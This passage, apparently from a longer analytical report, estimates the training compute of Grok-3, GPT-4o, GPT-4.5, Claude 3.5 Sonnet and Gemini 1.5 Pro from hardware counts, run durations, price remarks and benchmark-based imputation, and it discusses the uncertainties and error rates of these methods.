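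The second 100,000 GPUs almost certainly came too late for Grok-3's pretraining, which was over by early January 2025. In *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI says that it doubled the cluster in 92 days and dates the full 200,000 GPUs to February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking. The first phase took 122 days, so about two months must have passed before the doubling began, and it would then have run from early November to early February. If it had instead begun on 2 September, it would have ended on 3 December, with a month of pretraining left. New GPUs may have joined the run as they arrived, but xAI has not claimed this. Its release post mentions the 200,000-GPU cluster only as where it was preparing to train larger models.

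The GPU count is also uncertain. The same xAI page gives both 200,000 and 180,000 GPUs for the cluster and calls them all H100s, while Epoch AI lists 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. Hetzner describes the H200 as roughly twice as powerful as the H100, which would raise the total in H100 equivalents, but Epoch AI counts each H200 as one H100. The speeds xAI quoted can also mislead. Buntz reports up to 4 quadrillion operations per second per GPU, which is the FP8 peak with sparsity and four times the dense BF16 peak.

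It is also uncertain whether one job could use the whole building. The first 100,000 GPUs are in four halls of 25,000 each, and Lockwood reports rumours that xAI didn't design the halls to run as a single system. xAI calls Colossus a single interconnected cluster, and Epoch AI quotes the company as "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs" in February 2025. This could mean one job on that many GPUs or several jobs that used that many in total.

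To do 3.0×10^26 FLOP in 125 days, xAI would have needed about 70,000 H100s running in BF16 at 40 percent utilization, or 47,000 in FP8 at 30 percent, which is two or three halls' worth. If each run was confined to one hall, as the strongest form of the rumour has it, 25,000 GPUs would have needed almost a year in BF16. Either the halls worked together or Grok-3 took much less compute than Musk's statement implies.

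Not all of Colossus's GPU-hours went into pretraining Grok-3. xAI also used the cluster to run smaller models that wrote synthetic training text, according to Buntz, and it was still training Grok 3 mini and the reasoning versions of Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini when it released them. The number of chips in Memphis became even less informative about xAI's own models in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's capacity.

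GPUs can also sit idle or work slowly. In 2026, The Information cited an internal memo reporting that xAI's utilisation had been around 11 percent in the preceding weeks, on a fleet of about 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors have trouble getting above 40 percent. Utilisation is low partly because researchers use GPUs in bursts and use them less while they study the results and decide what to try next.

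Half a million GPUs at 11 percent utilization do as much useful work as 137,500 at 40 percent. But 11 percent is a poor guess for the autumn of 2024, because the memo describes xAI's fleet long after Grok-3, and a single large pretraining run usually achieves much higher utilization than a mix of experiments. If Colossus had run at 11 percent, its 100,000 H100s would have done only 1.2×10^26 FLOP in the 125 days before pretraining ended.

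## GPT-4o and GPT-4.5: estimating OpenAI's runs from outside

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It published no compute or token figures for either model and, unlike xAI, said little about its hardware. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls the model "very large and compute-intensive" and says only that the company trained it on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers.

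Outsiders have had to estimate OpenAI's training compute from leaks, prices, satellite images and test scores. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 2.6×10^26 FLOP based on assumptions about hardware, but only 6.4×10^25, about a quarter as much, based on test scores. The higher figure has better evidence, although some of that evidence has weakened since Epoch AI first used it.

### GPT-4 as the yardstick

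Most estimates of OpenAI's later models start from GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI withheld that model's size, hardware and training compute too. In July 2023, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) described the model in detail for subscribers of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and copies of the figures spread online. One copy, *GPT-4 Tokens*, reports that training used about 25,000 A100s (the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100) for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilisation.

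An A100 has a BF16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s. With the middle of each range, the chip-time formula gives:

25,000 × 312×10^12 × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.2×10^25 FLOP

The ends of the ranges give 1.9×10^25 and 2.4×10^25 FLOP. The leak's total is 2.15×10^25, and Epoch AI lists 2.1×10^25, also estimated from hardware and duration.

Counting operations gives about the same estimate. The leaked description has about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, including repeats, which makes 2.2×10^25 FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the inputs to both estimates come from the same leak, and whoever compiled it may have calculated one set from the other.

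The number of chips is less settled than the total compute. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), also published by SemiAnalysis a year later, gives the same 2.15×10^25 FLOP and 90 to 100 days but puts the cluster at about 20,000 A100s, which requires utilisation of about 42 percent. The leak reported much lower utilisation and attributed it to an "absurd number of failures", so the two accounts differ on how well the run went as well as on how many chips it used.

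OpenAI has never confirmed any of this, but 2×10^25 FLOP is still a usable yardstick for how quickly hardware advanced. Patel and Nishball calculated that 100,000 H100s could repeat the GPT-4 run in four days using FP8. According to Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data centre could do more than 20 such runs a month by December 2025.

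### GPT-4o: probably close to GPT-4

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1×10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP, roughly half to two and a half times as much as GPT-4, with a 10 percent chance that the true figure is lower and a 10 percent chance that it is higher. Its list of large models gives a single estimate of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, based on test scores. Llama 3.1 405B has the same figure by coincidence. Epoch AI's estimates of this kind are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

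The case for a low figure is mostly about the cost of serving users. Patel and Nishball wrote in June 2024 that OpenAI had gained more compute but had mostly used it for "smaller, overtrained, cheaper to inference models", including GPT-4o. OpenAI later charged $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-4o, which would be hard to do with hundreds of billions of active parameters. One guess based on the price is about 100 billion. At that size, each estimate of training compute implies a number of tokens:

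| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens, with 100 billion active parameters |
|---|---|
| 1×10^25 | 17 trillion |
| 2.2×10^25 | 37 trillion |
| 3.8×10^25 | 63 trillion |
| 5×10^25 | 83 trillion |
| 1×10^26 | 167 trillion |

The largest token count any developer disclosed in 2024 was 18 trillion. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o on many more tokens, since it could repeat text and also used images and sound. But the estimates in the upper rows would require either a lot of repetition or a larger model than the price suggests.

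Some outsiders have argued for 10^26 FLOP, based on the chips OpenAI could get. A single data centre building with 32,000 H100s can perform about that much computation in three months at 40 percent utilisation in BF16. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, which isn't much for a flagship product that OpenAI expects to serve for a year or more. Heavy overtraining would also make each answer cheaper to produce.

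This argument shows how much compute OpenAI could have bought, not how much it used. GPUs were scarce, and those tied up in a long training run couldn't be used for experiments or to serve paying users, so the real cost to OpenAI may have been well above $2 per GPU-hour. GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-4 also doesn't require much more compute. DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, and OpenAI had more than a year to improve its data, architecture and post-training. GPT-4o's training compute seems most likely to have been within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

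### GPT-4.5 from chips and days

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called Orion internally, was a frontier model by training compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes it as the company's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet". The card at first also said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but OpenAI deleted that line within hours, as Fortune (2025) reported.

For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated the run's cost from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the price of a GPU-hour, because it had more evidence about those than about the number of operations. It gave each input a range, with a 10 percent chance that the true value is below the range and a 10 percent chance that it is above.

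The middle column below is the geometric mean of the low and high values (the square root of their product), which suits estimates that could be wrong by some factor in either direction. The last three rows are products of the inputs, and the compute figure assumes BF16 at 40 percent utilisation.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
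| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| GPU-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2×10^26 | 2.6×10^26 | 5.6×10^26 |

With ordinary averages, the midpoints would be 214 million GPU-hours, $480 million and 3.1×10^26 FLOP. Either way, the run used at least six times as many GPU-hours as Llama 3.1 405B.

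The outer columns exaggerate the uncertainty somewhat, since each sets every input at the same end of its range. If the errors are independent, there is an 80 percent chance that the run took between 107 and 320 million GPU-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, that is 1.5×10^26 to 4.6×10^26 FLOP.

The utilisation and the number format are also uncertain. Patel and Nishball report that AI labs were reaching 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit formats and 35 percent in FP8 on their largest H100 runs, before counting some of the losses from hardware failures. At 35 percent in BF16, Meta's average with lost time included, the middle estimate falls to 2.3×10^26 FLOP. At 35 percent in FP8, it rises to 4.6×10^26, the same as Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3. OpenAI mentioned lower-precision training when it presented GPT-4.5, so the FP8 case is plausible.

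Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Patel and Nishball wrote on 17 June that OpenAI had only recently begun training its next tier of model, which supports the start date. However, a press report quoted in *GPT 5*, a web page that collects information about OpenAI's models, says that the company did at least two large training runs for Orion, each lasting months, and that both fell short of researchers' hopes. If OpenAI abandoned one of them, its compute counts toward developing GPT-4.5 but not toward the final run.

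Other estimates are similar. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports guesses that the model used about ten times GPT-4's compute, with five times as many parameters and twice as much data. That would be 2.1×10^26 FLOP. But the article also suggests about 600 billion active parameters, which doesn't fit well with the tenfold figure because it is only about twice the leaked number for GPT-4. With twice GPT-4's tokens, such a model would have taken 9.4×10^25 FLOP. The tenfold figure is a guess about scale and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

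Epoch AI's later statements about cost vary. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million for pretraining as an illustration, but Epoch AI says in a footnote that it expects the cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million it gives for xAI's Grok 4. At $2 per GPU-hour and the usual 40 percent utilization, $200 million buys 1.4×10^26 FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, March 2026) repeats an estimate of about $500 million for all the final runs behind OpenAI's releases of the period. GPT-4.5 would account for nearly four fifths of that, but the total was built on the same GPT-4.5 inputs, so it can't confirm them.

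### The Arizona cluster

OpenAI owned few chips of its own in 2024 and trained in Microsoft's data centres. Epoch AI based its range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s on Microsoft's campus in Goodyear, Arizona, using satellite images and an outside estimate. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) described an air-cooled Arizona campus as Microsoft's largest training cluster at the time, and reported that the leading clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs that year.

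Epoch AI estimates the number of GPUs at a site from satellite images of its cooling equipment, since the GPUs themselves aren't visible. It identifies and measures the chillers and cooling towers, then infers how much power the whole site can use. That total is typically about 1.3 times the power available to the computers. Epoch divides the computers' share by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips, and checks the estimate against permits and company statements.

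Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, a page it updated in July 2026, dates the buildings like this:

| Date | Buildings running | Power for the computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | 1 | 40 MW | 29,000 |
| 16 January 2025 | 2 | 81 MW | 58,000 |
| 1 September 2025 | 4 | 202 MW | 205,000 |

If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, only one building was running, and it held fewer GPUs than the low end of Epoch AI's estimated range. The claim of 100,000 H100s that circulated in 2024 assumed three buildings of 48 megawatts each. So the two accounts roughly agree on how many GPUs one building can hold and differ mainly on how many buildings were in use.

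The dates and capacities are approximate. Epoch AI interpolated the opening dates between satellite images. TechSpot reported that its researchers also cautioned that their cooling model can be off by up to a factor of two, depending on fan speed. One building might therefore have held anywhere from 15,000 to 58,000 H100s. The images also don't show who was using the chips. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a "likely" user of the site, and Microsoft has since trained its own model there.

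A remark by Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explains part of the mismatch. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes him saying that the compute the model needed was not available in one cluster: "We had to go to multicluster training". The Arizona campus can't have been all the hardware, unless Tootoonchian was counting separate buildings or networks on one site as clusters. OpenAI could have used 29,000 GPUs in Goodyear and tens of thousands elsewhere.

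That keeps the range of 40,000 to 100,000 possible but leaves less evidence for it. If Goodyear was only one of several sites, its size is weak evidence of the total, though it does suggest a rough lower bound. At 40 percent utilisation in BF16, 29,000 H100s do 8.9×10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 1.6×10^26 in 165, passing 10^26 after 101 days. Any GPUs at a second site would add to this, though training across sites may have lowered utilisation. The new timeline is a reason to favour the lower half of the hardware range, between 1×10^26 and 2.6×10^26 FLOP.

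### The lower figure, from test scores

In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, imputed from benchmarks. That figure would imply utilisation below 10 percent in BF16 if the run took 185 million GPU-hours, the middle estimate. Even the low estimate, 40,000 GPUs for 90 days, would imply 21 percent.

Unlike a count of chips and days, an estimate imputed from benchmark scores depends on how well the model performs. If OpenAI got less performance from its compute than other developers did, the imputed estimate will be too low, even when the scores are accurate.

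There are signs that this happened. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that, in his view, OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. The choice of test also matters a great deal. OpenAI's own results show large gains over GPT-4o on some tests and small ones on others:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
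| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% |

On a test where most large models already score above 80 percent, a very large increase in compute may add only a few points, so a small change in the score changes the compute estimate a lot. GPT-4.5 is also above the range of models with known compute. The largest model in Epoch AI's published accuracy check was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and the method underestimated its compute by about a third.

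A fourfold error would be large but not extraordinary. In the same check, Epoch AI held out one model at a time and estimated its compute from the rest. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, and its 90 percent interval for the error extends to a factor of 5. As methods improve, newer models tend to score better for the same compute, which should have raised the estimate for GPT-4.5. If the hardware estimate is right, other effects outweighed this one and made the estimate too low.

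Prices are another argument against the low figure. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-4o at its launch and $2.50 after a price cut. Fortune puts the difference at 15 to 30 times. Some of that may reflect a higher profit margin or the inefficiency of serving a model with few users, so suppose that GPT-4.5 had only five times as many active parameters as GPT-4o. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores, 6.4×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 3.8×10^25 for GPT-4o, would then mean that GPT-4.5 trained on only a third as many tokens. That is possible if OpenAI had heavily overtrained GPT-4o, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's description of GPT-4.5 as the product of scaling up "compute and data".

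The 6.4×10^25 figure may also be out of date. The list describes the field as of mid-2025 and shows Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as still in training. Its note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as "next-generation" models by compute, although the table gives Grok-3 seven times as much. Epoch AI's later writing on costs relies on the hardware estimate, and Epoch AI doesn't seem to use the 6.4×10^25 figure much outside the list.

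### Whether a 2024 run passed 10^26 FLOP

At least one of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 almost certainly used more than 10^26 FLOP, and the evidence for each is largely separate. For Grok-3, it consists mainly of xAI's statements about its cluster and about how the model's training compute compared with Grok-2's. Even the lowest reading of those statements gives 1.2×10^26 FLOP. For GPT-4.5, the evidence is the hardware, the dates and the price. Both models could have fallen short only if xAI had overstated its run and OpenAI had also used far fewer GPUs, or used them far less efficiently, than outsiders believe.

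GPT-4.5 alone probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, though this is less certain, at perhaps 80 percent. At 40 percent utilisation, every combination of Epoch AI's inputs gives a total above 10^26. With the middle inputs, the total stays above that threshold unless utilisation falls below 15 percent. But the revised Arizona timeline allows for a smaller cluster, and the test scores suggest a lower total.

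Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok-3 as the first model in its data above the threshold, which is consistent with the 6.4×10^25 figure on Epoch's list. But if the hardware estimate is right, OpenAI finished a run of this size around September 2024, about three months before xAI finished pretraining Grok-3, although xAI released its model ten days earlier. The estimates are too rough to tell which run was larger.

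OpenAI's other language models of the period probably used less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that the company built its reasoning models, o1 and the first version of o3, on GPT-4o or its smaller version, and that this added 1 to 30 percent to the base model's compute. Even the highest values give a total of only 6.5×10^25 FLOP. The compute for the video generator Sora Turbo is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI's range runs from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

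Probably no training run in 2024 reached 10^27 FLOP. Under the most generous assumptions here (100,000 H100s running for 165 days in FP8 at 35 percent utilisation), GPT-4.5 would have taken 9.9×10^26 FLOP. You estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP needs at least 200,000 GPUs. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run.

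## Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro: estimates from a price remark and from test scores

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Neither company published its model's size, token count or training compute. Outsiders have identified a cluster where GPT-4.5 was likely trained, but they have not done so for either of these models. Estimates therefore rely on one remark about what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train, Google's statements about its hardware, and test scores.

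Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took between 2×10^25 and 4×10^25 FLOP, a range that runs from GPT-4's training compute to Llama 3.1 405B's. The usual estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 1.6×10^25 FLOP, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### From dollars to FLOP

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called Claude 3.5 Sonnet "a mid-sized model that cost a few $10M's to train" and declined to give an exact number. He distinguished the cost of training one model from a company's total research spending, so the figure presumably covers the final run and not the experiments before it.

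Dividing the cost by the price of a GPU-hour gives the number of GPU-hours, and the chip-time formula does the rest:

training compute ≈ (cost ÷ price per GPU-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Amodei gave only the first input, and only roughly. The table works through a low and a high set of assumptions, both for H100s.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | $40 million | $80 million |
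| Price per GPU-hour | $4 | $2 |
| GPU-hours | 10 million | 40 million |
| Peak speed | 989 TFLOP/s (BF16) | 1,979 TFLOP/s (FP8) |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% |
| Useful speed per GPU | 297 TFLOP/s | 990 TFLOP/s |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.1×10^25 | 1.4×10^26 |

The remark is consistent with about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The cost, the price and the number format each widen the range by a factor of 2, and utilisation widens it by another factor of 1.7.

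The high column is hard to believe because the leading labs' largest H100 runs reached only about 35 percent utilisation in FP8. At that utilisation, the high result drops to 1.0×10^26.

An estimate of $80 million is probably too high as well, judging by another passage in the essay. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek-V3 was behind the American models by a factor of about 2 in compute. A model like V3 should therefore cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier. Amodei wrote that V3, even at the cost DeepSeek reported, was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". If that holds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model cost at most eight times V3's roughly $6 million, or $48 million. This is only a rough upper limit, because the argument is loose and covers GPT-4o too.

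At $2 per GPU-hour and 40 percent utilisation in BF16, $30 million buys 2.1×10^25 FLOP and $48 million buys 3.4×10^25. At $3 per GPU-hour, the same sums buy a third less. Amodei dated the training to 9 to 12 months before the essay, or roughly January to April 2024. At $2 per GPU-hour, $48 million buys 24 million GPU-hours, which would occupy about 11,000 H100s for three months. That is fewer H100s than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

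### Other evidence on Claude

Two statements from Anthropic also suggest that the top of the range is too high. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (June 2024) says that the model did not reach four times the "effective compute" of Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best, which would have triggered a full round of safety tests. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more operations, so unless Anthropic's methods got worse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have used less than four times as many operations as Opus. Epoch AI estimates Claude 3 Opus at 1.6×10^25 FLOP, which would cap Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 6.4×10^25. This cap is only as reliable as the Opus estimate, which Epoch AI imputed from test scores.

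The other statement is about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. *A new generation of AIs*, an early review, reports that Anthropic got in touch to explain that this model cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. The same amount of money probably bought less than 10^26 FLOP for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet too.

The assumption that Anthropic used H100s may be wrong. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) lists hardware from Amazon's and Google's cloud services without naming the chips. The software it lists includes JAX, which Google uses to program its TPUs, and Triton, a language mainly for GPUs, so Anthropic may have used both kinds of chip. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic and may not have charged it the market price. If Anthropic got more arithmetic per dollar than a customer renting H100s, the estimates above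 are too low.

Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6×10^25 FLOP, a figure imputed from test scores. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40 percent utilisation in BF16, this would cost $51 million, which just about fits the price remark of "a few $10M's". In the same list, a note on a later Claude model gives a likely range of 1×10^25 to 4×10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The price remark best fits the upper half of that range.

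### How to compare TPUs with GPUs

Google trains its models on TPUs grouped into pods, which are sets of chips with direct high-speed links between them. The speeds and pod sizes in the table come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives a pod's peak speed divided by that of one H100.

| Chip | Year | Peak TFLOP/s in BF16 | Chips per pod | H100s with the same peak |
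|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 4,096 | 1,100 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 8,960 | 4,200 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 9,216 | 21,500 |

One H100 has the peak of 3.6 TPU v4s or 2.2 TPU v5ps, so a headline count of Google's chips from this period suggests more computing power than they had. One Ironwood, in contrast, has the peak of 2.3 H100s. For the two older chips, outsiders can ignore the number format, which could otherwise change an estimate by a factor of 2, because the v4 has no 8-bit mode and the v5p runs no faster in 8 bits than in 16.

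### What Google's reports disclose

*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, says the company trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on "a large fleet" of TPU v4s in several data centres. It doesn't give the number of chips or the length of the training run.

Training one model in several places is feasible because little data has to travel between them. A TPU v4 pod has about 130 terabytes of memory, more than 25 times what the training state of Llama 3.1 405B occupies, so even a very large model fits into a single pod. Google split the model across the chips of each pod and gave each pod different text. The pods only had to combine their corrections to the model's weights after each step, over the ordinary network between data centres.

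Within a pod, optical switches connect blocks of 64 chips and can rearrange them in about ten seconds. Google kept a few blocks in each pod as spares. It also kept copies of the model's state in memory, so that after a failure the affected chips could load an intact copy from another part of the system instead of a checkpoint from storage. The report gives a goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on useful new steps, of 97 percent for the largest run, up from 85 percent for earlier models. This figure is comparable to Meta's "more than 90 percent" but not to utilisation, which Google doesn't report.

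*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Google moved to the TPU v5p and trained these later models on several v5p pods, again in more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but each delayed training by only tens of seconds because the run continued without the failed chips. Failures had interrupted a run on Meta's cluster less often, about once every three hours, but each one stopped the whole run.

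Jouppi and colleagues compare a goodput of 93 percent for Gemini 2.5 with 97 percent for the first Gemini, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The 93 percent is the share of time the chips spent computing, and about 4.5 percent of the steps they computed were repeats. Without those repeats, the share is about 89 percent.

Google discloses more about its small models. *Gemma* (2024), the report on a family of models that anyone can download, states that Google trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 4,096 TPU v5e chips, a cheaper type, and the 2-billion-parameter model on 512.

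### Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro

Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5.0×10^25 FLOP, based on what is known of the hardware and on test scores. The Information reported that Google had gathered 77,000 TPU v4s for Gemini, and another estimate is 14 pods, or about 57,000 chips. 57,000 TPU v4s have about the same peak speed as 16,000 H100s, almost exactly the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

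At 40 percent utilisation, 14 pods would need 92 days to do 5.0×10^25 FLOP, and 77,000 chips would need 68 days. Nobody outside Google knows how long the run took. In four months, the 14 pods would do 6.5×10^25 FLOP and the 77,000 chips would do 8.8×10^25. Google may also have used some of the 77,000 chips for smaller Gemini models, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 5×10^25 to 9×10^25 FLOP.

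According to its report, Google chose the number of tokens for its largest models using the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues, who recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. If Ultra is a dense model, 5.0×10^25 FLOP at that ratio implies about 650 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. At 40 tokens per parameter, close to the optimum Meta found for its own data, it implies about 460 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

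Gemini 1.5 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. In Google's announcement, *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that it matched Ultra in quality "while using less compute", but they gave no ratio. Google did not train Gemini models on the TPU v5p until after the 1.5 series, so it presumably used the v4 for 1.5 Pro, as it had for Ultra. Epoch AI estimated from test scores alone that training took 1.6×10^25 FLOP, a third of its figure for Ultra.

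The scores of the two models show how much depends on the hardware evidence. Anthropic tabulated both sets of published results in March 2024:

| Test | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 53.2% | 58.5% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4% | 71.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 83.6% | 84.0% |

Someone with only these scores would conclude that the models took about the same amount of compute. Google's own statement rules that out.

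### Reading compute off test scores

For benchmark imputation, Epoch AI fits a separate curve for each test, with the score plotted against the logarithm of training compute. In its simplest form the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

where C is training compute, m marks the point where the model gets half the questions right, and k sets how steep the rise is. The curve is S-shaped because very small models barely beat guessing and very large ones run out of questions to get right.

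Epoch AI estimates a model's unknown compute separately from each test and takes the median. For 2024 models, it fitted the curves only to models that scored at least as well for their compute as the Llama 3 family. Including older models would have made the compute estimates for Claude and Gemini too high.

The median matters because the models' ranking depends on the test. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 5.8 points ahead of GPT-4o on the science test GPQA Diamond and 5.5 points behind on MATH. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models differ by only 5 percent.

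Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10^24 FLOP, GPQA Diamond scores rise about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so one point corresponds to 21 percent more compute. Near the top of a curve, a point corresponds to a larger increase. By the formula above, a one-point error at a score of 90 percent shifts the logarithm of the compute estimate 2.8 times as far as the same error at 50 percent.

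The same model's score can vary by several points depending on how the developer runs the test. According to Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4 percent on GPQA Diamond with no worked examples in the prompt and 53.3 percent with five. On Denain's slope, that difference corresponds to 1.7 times the compute. When Anthropic had the model answer each question 32 times and kept the most common answer, the score rose to 59.5 percent, which corresponds to a further factor of 3.3.

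Developers also improve a model after its first release. Between the March and June comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 58.5 to 67.7 percent on MATH and from 71.9 to 84.1 percent on HumanEval. If these gains came mostly from post-training, the model's training compute hardly changed, but an estimate based on the June scores would be much higher than one based on the March scores.

Developers also report different tests, which makes their models harder to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduces a statistical method that puts many tests on one scale, so that two models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. This helps when data are missing or tests have become too easy. Estimating training compute from a model's position on the scale would still require an assumption about how efficiently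 the developer trained it.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI checked the method on models whose compute it knew by leaving one out, fitting the curves to the others and estimating the missing model's compute. For the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
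| Qwen2-72B | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (family left out) | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 |

Applying the average error, a factor of 2.2 (90 percent interval 1.1 to 5.0), gives a range of 7×10^24 to 3.5×10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.6×10^25 to 7.9×10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The price remark therefore sets a tighter upper limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

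Seven estimates of six models are a small sample for estimating an error rate. The results also depend on the choice of reference models. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is a third too low when the fit includes Meta's smaller models and a fifth too high when it excludes them.

Some of the misses have plausible explanations. DeepSeek-V2 is an efficient mixture of experts, and it scored like a conventional model with several times its compute. Meta heavily overtrained the 8B model, so its scores were low for its compute. Anthropic may well have overtrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, which would make the imputed figure too low.

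### Efficiency and distillation

Better training methods make compute estimates based on test scores too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes such an improvement as a shift of the whole curve of score against compute to the left, so the same score now takes less compute. An estimate from the old curve will therefore be higher than the compute the developer used.

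Researchers dispute how fast the curve moves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, including Amodei's, that are all roughly three- or fourfold a year. At that rate, imputation overstates the compute of a model six months newer than the reference models by a factor of 1.7 to 2. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a far higher rate by tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. At 60-fold a year, six months would inflate an estimate nearly eightfold. That analysis depends on subjective weights for the levels. Any such study also needs compute figures that don't come from test scores, which is why Epoch AI warns users of its data to leave imputed figures out.

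Epoch AI didn't impute compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out later than the other models, and progress in the meantime would have made its compute look too large. Curves fitted to Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2 may understate the compute of Gemini 1.5 Pro, because Google announced it before those models came out. But its mixture-of-experts design suggests that Google's methods may already have been ahead of theirs, which would raise the estimate. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

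Distillation also makes estimates too high. In distillation, a small model learns from the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. The small model then scores better than its training compute would suggest. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google distilled the smaller models in the 1.5 and 2.5 series, from the Flash size down. Gemini 1.5 Pro is larger than Flash, so distillation probably doesn't affect its estimate. Anthropic was rumoured to have trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the help of a larger unreleased model, but Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model was involved.

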